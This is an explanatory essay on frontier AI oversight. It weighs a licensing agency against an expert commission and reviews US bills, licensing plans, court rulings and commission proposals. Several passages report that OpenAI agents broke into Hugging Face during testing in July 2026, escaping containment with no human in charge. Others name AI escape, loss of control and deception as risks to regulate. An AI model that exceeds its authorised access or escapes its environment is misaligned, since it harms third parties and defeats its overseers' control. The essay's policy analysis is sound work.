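# Licensing agency or expert commission: who should oversee the most powerful AI systems

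## What the two designs are and how they differ

Frontier AI oversight is government supervision of the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. General-purpose models are built for many jobs. The same model can draft a contract, write software or, with the right tools attached, work as an agent, which is a program that carries out tasks without constant human supervision. Few companies build frontier models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and leading figures at all four backed a slower pace of development in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

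A company has to know in advance whether a law covers it, so "the most capable of its day" is little use as a legal definition. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of several rival bills, therefore uses computing power as the measure. Its threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A developer knows how much computing power a model used before anyone has tested it, but that is only a rough proxy for what the model can do. The bill also allows officials to raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below it.

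One danger is that a person may misuse a model, for instance to get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that public sources would not give. Another is that a model may commit an attack or a theft with no human meaningfully in charge, or escape its developer's control altogether. The FRONTIER Act defines these as catastrophic risks when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An attack with no human meaningfully in charge has already happened on a smaller scale. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported, but the case for guarding against cyberattacks and weapons does not depend on that claim.

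### What a licence is

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defines a permit as an agency's discretionary, judicially reviewable permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. Under this design, Congress would first forbid companies to train, use or release a covered model. Each developer would then have to persuade a licensing agency, the public body with the power to grant permits, to lift the ban in its own case.

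A requirement's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a licence. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies work, defines "license" to include registrations and charters. Some registrations are licences (nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency agrees to register it), while others are only entries on a list. A better test is whether the activity stays prohibited if officials do nothing, as it does under a licence.

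Under a licence, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. Under registration in the ordinary sense, the developer files its details and can proceed without waiting for approval. Disclosure also lets the developer proceed, but it must publish something, such as a safety plan or test results. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company kept to its plan or to some standard. A bad audit may lead to a fine, but it does not by itself stop a release. Liability applies only after somebody has suffered harm and sues.

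Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traced support for licensing to the worry that some harms would be too severe to remedy with compensation after the fact. The worry is reasonable, since compensation is not much help after an engineered pandemic and no company can pay out more than it owns. But licensing is not the only alternative. Government can also keep an emergency power to stop developers, who are free to proceed until an official orders them to stop. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes such a power in the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under licensing the developer has to justify being allowed to proceed.

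A release gate is a rule that bars a developer from releasing a model until a review is finished or permission is given. Requiring a licence to release a model is one kind of release gate, but some gates are weaker. For example, a law might make the developer wait 30 days while government scientists test the model, then allow the release whatever they find.

Licences also vary widely in how much they require. In what ACUS calls specific permitting, an agency investigates each application and writes conditions for that applicant. In general permitting, it approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who meets the conditions may go ahead. ACUS recommends leaning towards specific permits when the effects are large, when they vary widely from case to case, and when the agency needs detailed information about the activity. Frontier models seem to meet all three criteria. However,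 ACUS notes that the strictest specific permits require so much money, information and time that they closely resemble prohibitions.

Smith outlined a system that would require separate licences for assembling the computing hardware, training a model and deploying it. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single licence at deployment would be simpler, but it would come too late to prevent some dangers. For example, a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before the developer had applied to release it.

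### Three things called a commission

The word "commission" causes confusion in this debate because it refers to bodies that have almost nothing in common except having several members.

A study commission is temporary. US law does not define a congressional commission, but the working definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) is a temporary, independent body of several members that Congress creates to advise or commemorate. The relevant ones here are what the Service calls policy commissions, which study a problem or investigate an event and typically report to Congress with recommendations. The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) was one. A policy commission dissolves after it reports, and Congress may ignore its recommendations.

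A standing panel also gives advice, but it is permanent and works beside a body with legal power. The standard American example is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under the statute on GovInfo, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints up to fifteen members for four-year terms to review the safety studies and licence applications the commission refers to them. They report on a reactor's hazards but do not decide whether anyone may build it. The committee was still in the federal regulations on eCFR in July 2026.

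The members of a regulatory commission, by contrast, govern by voting on binding rules and individual cases. The Federal Trade Commission, as described in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), has five commissioners with seven-year terms who can issue rules with the force of law, enforce them through in-house proceedings and sue companies in federal court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is both a regulatory commission and a licensing agency, because it also issues licences.

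An expert commission, as an alternative to a licensing agency, is a panel whose members are chosen for their expertise and who investigate, advise or set standards. The term here covers both study commissions and standing panels, but not a regulatory commission, even if its members are experts.

### Power and composition

The choice between an agency and a commission involves two separate choices. The first is whether the body can refuse permission or only advise. The second is whether its decisions are made by one person with a supporting staff or by a panel. Either answer to the first can go with either answer to the second.

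| | One head with staff | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| May refuse permission | Environmental Protection Agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| May only advise | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards |

The top-left body is a single-headed agency, in which one administrator makes the decisions. The body below it is an office in the Commerce Department that was working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The office has a director and scientists but cannot veto a model.

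People who argue for "an agency" against "a commission" usually have opposite corners of this table in mind, a single administrator who can refuse permission and a panel that can only advise. They then credit the number of people in charge with advantages that come from the body's powers, or the reverse. A panel with the power to refuse, in the top-right corner, also offers the deliberation among several informed people that makes a commission attractive. The legal scholar Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, treats the two choices separately. He sees a good argument for a multimember body, and considers five members a good number, because such a body is more deliberative and brings in more perspectives at the top. On whether it should license anything, he writes only that this "is not clear".

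The right-hand column also shows that a government can have both designs at once, since the committee on reactor safeguards advises the commission that grants the licences.

The table does not cover two kinds of private body. Independent evaluators test models or audit developers. The FRONTIER Act would license these evaluators, calling them independent verification organisations, but would not license the models themselves. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds, sets and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers.

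### The minimum of administrative law

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined whether older statutes could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, and concluded that they could support only parts of one. The Commerce Department, for example, already required licences to export advanced chips to China, but its export rules generally did not cover software that a developer had published for anyone to download. A full licensing agency would almost certainly need a new, clearly worded statute. The Supreme Court has already cut back agencies' power to regulate under unclear statutes, according to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*.

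Agencies fill in most of the detail of a statute through rulemaking. A rule applies generally and to future conduct. Agencies usually make rules by notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, anyone may object, and the agency considers the objections before it issues the final text. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first rules. Applying a rule to one company, for example by granting or refusing it a licence, is a separate step that results in an order.

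A party that loses under an agency's rule or order can usually challenge it in court, where judges ask whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. Courts generally can't review non-binding advice. This makes an advisory panel quicker and safer to run, but also easier to disregard.

How officials are appointed depends on their rank. The president nominates the most senior officials, and the Senate must consent. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers", who work under a superior. The FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of an under secretary to a department head, the commerce secretary.

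The law on removing commissioners has just changed. For ninety years Congress could bar the president from dismissing members of regulatory commissions except for stated causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate ruling the same day. Congress can still make a commission harder to control, for instance by requiring a supermajority vote, but the Research Service warns that such measures may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

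The more power Congress gives an AI regulator, the less it can shield the regulator's members from the White House. According to the Court's syllabus, the official summary of the decision, the old precedent survives only as an observation about agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". A panel that only advises might fit that description, but a commission that can refuse a licence almost certainly does not.

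### Capture, legitimacy and the four tests

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions shift towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's. Officials can come to favour the industry in good faith, without taking bribes, if they come from it, depend on it for information and hear from few other people. Capture can produce burdensome rules as well as lax ones. Smith warned that excessively complex requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

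A body has legitimacy when those it binds or affects accept its authority as rightful. The justices in *Slaughter* disagreed, in effect, about where legitimacy comes from. For the majority, it comes from elections, because officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, stressed that Congress had created many of these agencies to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge, the ABA Journal reported.

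Members of Congress proposed both designs in 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced models, while the sponsors of the National AI Commission Act in the House wanted a temporary panel to study regulation first. Smith, writing that winter, noted many calls for "a new agency or an independent commission" to run a licensing system. Such a commission would have had the power to refuse licences, whereas the House bill's panel would have written reports.

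Four tests help in choosing between the two designs. Speed is whether the body can make decisions before the technology changes, and Smith thought it might be the most important attribute. Expertise is whether the body's own people can judge a frontier model, when most of those who understand such models work in industry or universities. Capture is whether the body comes to serve the interests of the few companies it has dealt with for years. Legitimacy is whether those companies and everyone else will accept its decision when it orders a company to stop.

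## The case for a licensing agency

The argument for licensing frontier models borrows heavily from the history of medicines. In 1937 an American drug company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock, but more than 100 people died before they had finished. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI, opens with this disaster because it led Congress to pass a law in 1938 that barred companies from selling a new drug until they had given the FDA evidence that it was safe.

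The law was weak at first because the FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of safety and effectiveness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had protected Americans by rejecting the application to sell thalidomide in the United States, where *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births at 17.

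In his studies of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this kind of system approval regulation. The regulator decides whether to license a product based on experiments on the product itself. Older kinds of licence, such as a pub's, don't require such experiments.

### Why supporters want a power to refuse

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that three features of frontier models make it risky to wait for harm before acting: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and models spread quickly. Some harms would be permanent because of this spread. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, amount to a single computer file. Once a developer has published that file or a thief has copied it, nobody can recover it the way FDA inspectors recovered the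 remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

Supporters also argue that developers know far more about their models than the state does. That is true but understates the problem, because an AI company may itself be unaware of a dangerous capability that nobody predicted or looked for. Massengill likewise had no toxicity results to withhold, because it had never run the test.

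American enforcement agencies can already issue subpoenas, but as the AI Now Institute points out in its study of FDA-style regulation, a subpoena obtains only testimony and documents that already exist. A subpoena to Massengill would have produced documents about flavour but no safety tests. The FDA can make companies create new evidence because it controls entry to the market. The institute doubted that fines could achieve this, because the largest technology companies can treat them as little more than a routine expense.

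Congress could order developers to run certain tests and publish the results, so supporters of licensing go too far when they claim that only a power to refuse will produce evidence. A licence also requires somebody outside the company to judge whether the evidence is good enough before the product is released. If the tests are weak, the developer has to wait, which gives it a strong reason to run better ones. Under a reporting law, it could publish the same weak tests and release the model immediately.

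A company that needs good results before it can sell also has an incentive to make them look better than they are, and *Certified Safe* concedes that applicants might report their experiments fraudulently. A licensing agency would therefore need staff who could inspect the tests and repeat them.

Competition between companies is another argument for licensing. The company that develops a powerful system first keeps most of the reward, while a disaster would harm everybody, so each company is tempted to skimp on testing. Licensing them all to the same standard removes some of the advantage of skimping, but only for companies within the regulator's reach. *Certified Safe* accepts that rules so burdensome that the United States lost its lead would defeat part of their purpose.

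### The proposals of 2023

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that the United States needed a licensing regime and guarantees of security before developers deployed their models. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar request.

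Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework that September. To get a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could also have audited applicants. These conditions mostly concern the company, so a regulator applying them would mainly judge whether a developer was competent to build and release models, whereas the FDA approves a particular drug. An agency could license the company, the model or both, and the choice matters a good deal once models change after approval.

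Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote the fullest academic treatment that year and were more cautious than the politicians. They wanted safety standards, more information for regulators and a way to enforce the standards. Their options for enforcement were licensing and a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. They wrote of licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI, and they warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly.

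### A licence, step by step

*Certified Safe* sets out how a licence might work in practice. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, with a process adapted from the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. At the end of each stage, the developer needs the agency's agreement to continue.

The FRONTIER Act uses planned computing power to decide which developers enter the process. A company that intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations must report this before it starts training. Altman suggested a threshold based on capability, which would suit a licence to release a model better than a licence to train one, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. Company size, measured by revenue or spending, would be easier to check and would exempt start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.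 *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would combine computing power with benchmarks of general intelligence, and would start licensing training at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold.

The developer then applies to train the model. It describes the model's design, its training data and where it will be used, and provides a timetable for the training run. It also sets out its safety measures, shows that its data centres are secure against theft, and forecasts how capable the model will be at various points during training. Researchers can make such forecasts, within limits, because performance tends to improve in a regular way as computing power grows. If the developer predicts too much capability, it pays for safeguards it does not need, and if it predicts too little, the agency may halt the run.

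A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency officials reviews the application and decides whether training may begin. During training, inspectors compare the model's results with the forecasts. If the model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve much further, the board can order a pause.

While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements for the finished product, called the certification basis. The agency leads the drafting, and the developer plans an experiment to test whether the product meets each requirement. In aviation, such requirements can be exact. One FAA rule requires a two-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and it set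 32 for the Airbus A380.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks them. If the model passes, the agency issues an approval that states how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place. The approval for a public chatbot might be quite different from one for a model that only the developer's own staff may use.

Supervision continues after release, because new behaviour may appear when millions of people start using a model. The agency could order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024 until inspectors had examined them. A recall works on a model that customers reach through the developer's own computers, but it does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. For this reason, *Certified Safe* seems wrong, in the case of AI, to argue that any regulator with a recall power is in effect an approval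 regulator because it could withdraw a product the moment it went on sale.

The plan relies heavily on the FAA's record, which *Certified Safe* summarised in 2024 as two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Aircraft certification has probably saved many lives, but regulators can still approve a dangerous design.

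### Two bills that come close to licensing

Two Senate bills turned parts of this into legal text. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. That Congress ended weeks later without passing it. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. In February 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed that bill as proposed and not enacted.

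| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | A new under secretary of commerce | The secretary of energy |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations, for models that are general-purpose or built for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber work | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Loss of control, deception by the AI, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, erosion of civil liberties and labour markets |
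| Who tests | The developer, using an evaluation the government designs | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| What blocks release | An official's finding that the developer has not dealt adequately with the risks | The developer's refusal to take part or to hand over information |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |
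| Funding | $50 million | No new money |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years unless Congress renews it |

The 2024 bill would let officials block the deployment of an AI model. A developer would have to test its model, compare the results with what a person could do without it, and notify the under secretary, who could then open a review with a 90-day limit and prohibit deployment. The developer would be entitled to an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary, each also with a 90-day limit.

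But she would not have to open a review, and if she did nothing, the model would not be prohibited. The text does not expressly require the developer to wait out the 90 days, although the commerce secretary could write regulations on timing. This power is a veto rather than a licence, if a licence means that the activity stays prohibited unless officials approve it.

The 2025 bill has the opposite gap. It bans anyone from deploying a covered model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme and supplying what the department asks for, including the code, training data and weights. But a developer that does so could deploy a model that failed every test, because the bill contains no power to refuse a model over its results.

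Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a regulation blog, nevertheless called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. That description has some merit, because a secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more information, and a developer that refused would be breaking the law. But delaying a model with paperwork is a poor substitute for an open decision with reasons and an appeal, and the bill provides neither. A true release licence would need both the 2025 bill's initial ban and the 2024 bill's power to refuse.

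### Licences to develop and licences to release

Both bills define deployment as giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody. That includes publishing the weights but excludes everything a company does with a model on its own premises. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not releasing anything, so even a strict rule about release would not have applied.

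Requiring a license before release could even add to this kind of danger. Every serious licensing proposal would require more testing, and testing for dangerous capabilities involves encouraging a model to show them. An agency that looks only at the results may never ask whether the tests were safe to run.

The bills do place some duties on developers before release. The 2024 bill would require cybersecurity standards, but these are meant to protect weights and other secrets from intruders, while the incident at Hugging Face was caused by agents that escaped. The bill's standards for adversarial testing would apply during development and cover cyber risks, so officials could perhaps have used them to require better containment. The 2025 bill would have the Energy Department develop containment protocols, but only as recommendations.

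A licence to develop would deal with the problem more directly. Under *Certified Safe*, the application to train must include safety measures for training and early testing, and inspectors can check that they are in place. ControlAI would go further and have the regulator prohibit AI systems from escaping their designated environments. A regulator might still have missed the weakness in OpenAI's arrangements under either plan, but someone outside the company would have been responsible for looking.

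The risk of theft before release is the other main reason to start oversight early, since whoever steals the weights gets nearly everything the developer paid for. Refusing a license is also easier at the planning stage than when the model is complete and the company has customers waiting. By then the company has also spent the training budget, which for a leading model was already over $100 million in 2024.

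The drawback of requiring approval before training is that officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, using forecasts and promises instead of test results. They might block harmless research or approve a training run that turned out badly. *Certified Safe* therefore accepts that a government might start by requiring approval before release and add approval before training later. That order is easier politically, but it delays the requirement that would have mattered in July 2026.

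Some plans would also require licences for data centres. The 2024 bill would only make owners report the location of facilities capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which could reach the bill's training threshold in under twelve days at full speed. ControlAI would require a licence from 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre with that capacity would need more than three years to reach even ControlAI's training threshold, which is lower than the bill's, so the rule would cover many facilities that could not build a frontier model in any useful time. The group presumably wants to stop developers from splitting a large job among small sites, but its rule would require many more licences.

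China already checks some generative AI services before their public release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, providers do this before launch. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal testing, and neither would the American bills.

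Chinese companies have continued to release models under this system, which is some evidence that a checkpoint need not halt an industry. It is weaker evidence that a checkpoint would prevent a catastrophe, because the measures deal largely with what a service may say, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". A model could satisfy a political censor and still be able to help with a cyberattack.

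### Whether it could work

Many critics accept that frontier AI needs a regulator but doubt that licences are a practical tool. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and so oversaw more than three million radio licences, took this view in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He wanted a new agency with enforceable standards for everyone who offers AI, but without licences. He argued that licences protect the companies that hold them, a problem of regulatory capture, and he also doubted that licensing AI was feasible.

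Any fixed threshold goes out of date. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion had beaten it on a standard test of knowledge. The number of parameters is not the same as the computing power used in training, but a threshold based on computing power has the same problem, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. A threshold can also become too low. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models may cross it and overwhelm the agency with applications.

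The obvious reply is to let the regulator change the threshold, which neither Senate bill fully allows. Under the 2024 bill, the commerce secretary would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. Under the 2025 bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Legislators have reason to keep this power, because whoever sets the threshold decides which companies need permission. If they do delegate it, the AI Now Institute advises stating in the statute that the agency has the power to interpret it, because courts stopped deferring to agencies on ambiguous laws after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision.

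Wheeler's main practical objection was that anyone can download and alter open-weight models. He compared them to pirate radio: his commission once traced an illegal station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected "pirate AI" to be just as easy to run. Licensing only the largest developers would not affect any of this activity.

The comparison holds for using a model but not for building one. A person with a laptop can modify a model that somebody else has published, but training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and hardware. The review therefore has to come before publication, and both bills place it there by counting the release of an open model as deployment. If anything, the case for a review beforehand is stronger because nobody can recall published weights. This reply does not cover a model that falls below the threshold, was already public when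 the law took effect, or is published from abroad by a foreign company. The 2024 bill would apply to any covered model that users in the United States can reach, but American officials have little power over a company with no American business.

The bills may also cover more developers than their sponsors intended. The 2024 bill counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (gives it extra training for a particular purpose) as a developer, and the 2025 bill counts anyone who substantially modifies one for commercial use. A small firm that adapted a large open model could have the same duties as the company that built it.

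Frequent changes to models also make licensing difficult. An aircraft stays much the same after certification, but a developer may update a model every few weeks. A model can also improve without being altered, as capable models immediately did when prompted to reason in steps. If every update needs fresh approval, the agency will delay all of them, including security fixes. If updates are exempt, a developer could get a modest model approved and then turn it into a different one.

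For applications built on a licensed model, ControlAI proposes automatic approval of new submissions that closely resemble an existing licence and add no significant capability. That helps, although someone still has to decide what is significant, and the developer will usually know first. Neither Senate bill settles when an update becomes a new model. Licensing the company, as Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023, deals with updates better. The agency would approve the developer's procedure for testing updates and deciding which to report, and would punish the developer for breaking it.

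Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give some support to this approach, though they were not writing specifically about licences. They assumed that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules themselves. They therefore recommended starting with broad principles under close supervision, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improved. The drawback is that developers would not know exactly what they had to prove.

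That uncertainty leads to what is probably the most serious objection, which is that no list of requirements exists for frontier models comparable to the FAA's for aircraft. The FAA can demand a climb gradient of 1.2 per cent because engineers know what keeps an aircraft in the air. *Certified Safe* calls for a complete list of specific, testable requirements, but acknowledges that highly specific requirements may miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. It cites Carpenter, who examined the idea of an "FDA for AI" with Carson Ezell in 2024, on how hard it would be to write a sufficiently complete list.

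Supporters can answer that ignorance is a reason for caution, and that a developer who cannot show a model is safe should not release it. Applied literally, that rule would block every frontier model, because nobody can yet show that one is safe to the standard used in aviation. An agency that approved some models and refused others would need reasons it could defend in court. *Certified Safe* itself urged governments and researchers to improve the tests and begin defining when a model is ready for deployment before a licensing system started. The 2025 bill follows a similar order. It would give the energy secretary 360 days to learn from the testing programme and then recommend to Congress, among other things, what a licence should require.

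## The case for a commission of experts

The sponsors of the 2025 bill wanted officials to test models for almost a year before recommending what a licence should require. Supporters of an expert commission want that question settled before Congress gives anyone the power to refuse a licence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in June 2023 that lawmakers who tried to regulate AI straight away might not even be able to define it. *The National AI Commission Act* (2023), by the law firm Mintz, reports two other reasons he gave. The United States could watch how the European Union's AI Act performed and copy the parts that worked. A commission would also publish its reasoning, which Lieu thought better than private meetings between experts and individual members of Congress.

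A legislature that moves early may write the wrong rule into law. California's legislature moved early in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set standards for audits. It covered models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the law that eventually replaced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

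Events over the next few months gave him some support. Developers got large gains from inference scaling, which means using more computing power while a model works on an answer, as well as during training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 model also showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before. A law that counted only training operations would therefore have become a worse measure of a model's capability. But this mistake need not have been permanent, because SB 1047 would have let its board update the threshold by regulation. Neither of the Senate bills gives officials that power.

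*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used the history of the internet to show how early technical decisions can persist long after their risks have become clear. It concluded that governments should build safety in while the early choices are still open, though someone who favours a commission can treat the same history as a warning against haste. The report also discussed what an international scientific report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. A commission addresses only half of this dilemma, because it can improve the evidence but does not restrain developers while it sits.

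Supporters also hope that a balanced panel can reach agreements that Congress cannot. The response to Lieu's 2023 bill to create such a panel gave some sign of this. *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), published by Lieu's office, lists endorsements from groups that rarely want the same thing. Jason Oxman, head of a technology trade association, liked the idea of understanding AI before considering how to regulate it. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wanted a central authority to oversee advanced systems. Both could support a commission because it had not yet decided anything, which makes a commission easier to start but leaves all the hard bargaining to its members.

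### Two plans for a national commission

Lieu introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023) in the House with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. It would have created a 20-member study commission in the legislative branch, with ten appointees from each party. The president would have appointed eight members, four of them from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders in Congress. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber would have appointed three each. The bill set no voting rule, but any majority would have had to include at least one appointee from each party.

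Members needed a background in at least one of four fields: computing, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government. No field could account for a majority. Lieu said he kept these qualifications broad to allow a greater variety of members. The panel was designed more for balance than for expertise, since at least ten of its 20 members would have had no technical background in AI.

The timetable was fairly quick, with appointments due within 45 days of the bill becoming law and the first meeting within 60. The commission would have delivered an interim report, with proposals for any urgent action, six months after the last appointment. A final report, with a plan for "a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework", was due six months later. The commission would then have had up to a year to write a follow-up report and another 30 days to close down.

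Part of the commission's job was to recommend what government bodies the country needed and to say whether one could feasibly oversee powerful general-purpose systems. Federal agencies would have had to give it information on request. But the bill gave it no power to subpoena companies, a serious gap for a panel meant to find out what frontier developers know. If the commission could not get documents or testimony, it could only notify congressional committees and investigators.

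The House sent the bill to its science committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's page on the *National AI Commission Act* (2023) shows no later action. One reason may be that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced his own series of expert forums the day after the bill's introduction. Lieu said that this "sounds like a commission to me". Schumer held the forums, but no comprehensive AI law followed. If Congress had passed Lieu's bill that summer, the final report would have been due by about autumn 2024 and the follow-up a year later, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

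The idea returned after that attack. In October 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called for a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Zoë Baird had advised the commerce secretary under President Biden and once ran the Markle Foundation, which works on technology policy. Lieu wanted a commission because he doubted that anyone knew what to regulate, whereas Baird thinks the debate over whether to act should have ended when the people building AI began warning about it. She thinks a commission should now help decide what the government's role should be.

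She would have the commission answer four questions:

- What can the federal government already do, and what must it urgently build?
- What do developers and users of AI systems owe the public, and how should the law enforce it?
- How should information about risks pass between companies, agencies and allies?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird would put the leaders of the relevant congressional committees on the panel, alongside former officials, public interest groups, companies and independent experts. Legislators who helped write a proposal are more likely to pass it. But they may also bring the disagreements that the panel is meant to overcome.

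Baird wants independent reviewers embedded in AI companies and a government safety review right away, without waiting for the commission's report. Her timetable for the rest is very tight. She hopes a new Congress will be ready to legislate by the spring of 2027, but the commission's six months would run until late April even if counted from the day she published her article. To meet that schedule, Congress would have had to create the commission and fill its seats almost immediately.

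### What followed earlier commissions

Baird's main precedent is the 9/11 Commission. Congress created it in November 2002, it reported in July 2004, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December. Her own foundation convened a task force in 2002 that within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began using the plan before the commission had finished. Both cases are good evidence that experts can work quickly, and the first shows that Congress sometimes listens to them.

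Baird's other precedent is less encouraging. After the Cold War, some in Congress argued that the Central Intelligence Agency had lost its purpose. In 1996, a congressional commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards newer threats such as international terrorism. Baird rightly presents this as foresight, but it did not prevent the attacks of September 2001. People paid far more attention to the later commission because thousands had died.

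Congress has already had one major commission on AI. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to review the technology and recommend how to meet the country's security and defence needs, according to the Computing Research Association's *Computing Research Policy Blog*. Its 15 members came from government, universities and industry. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

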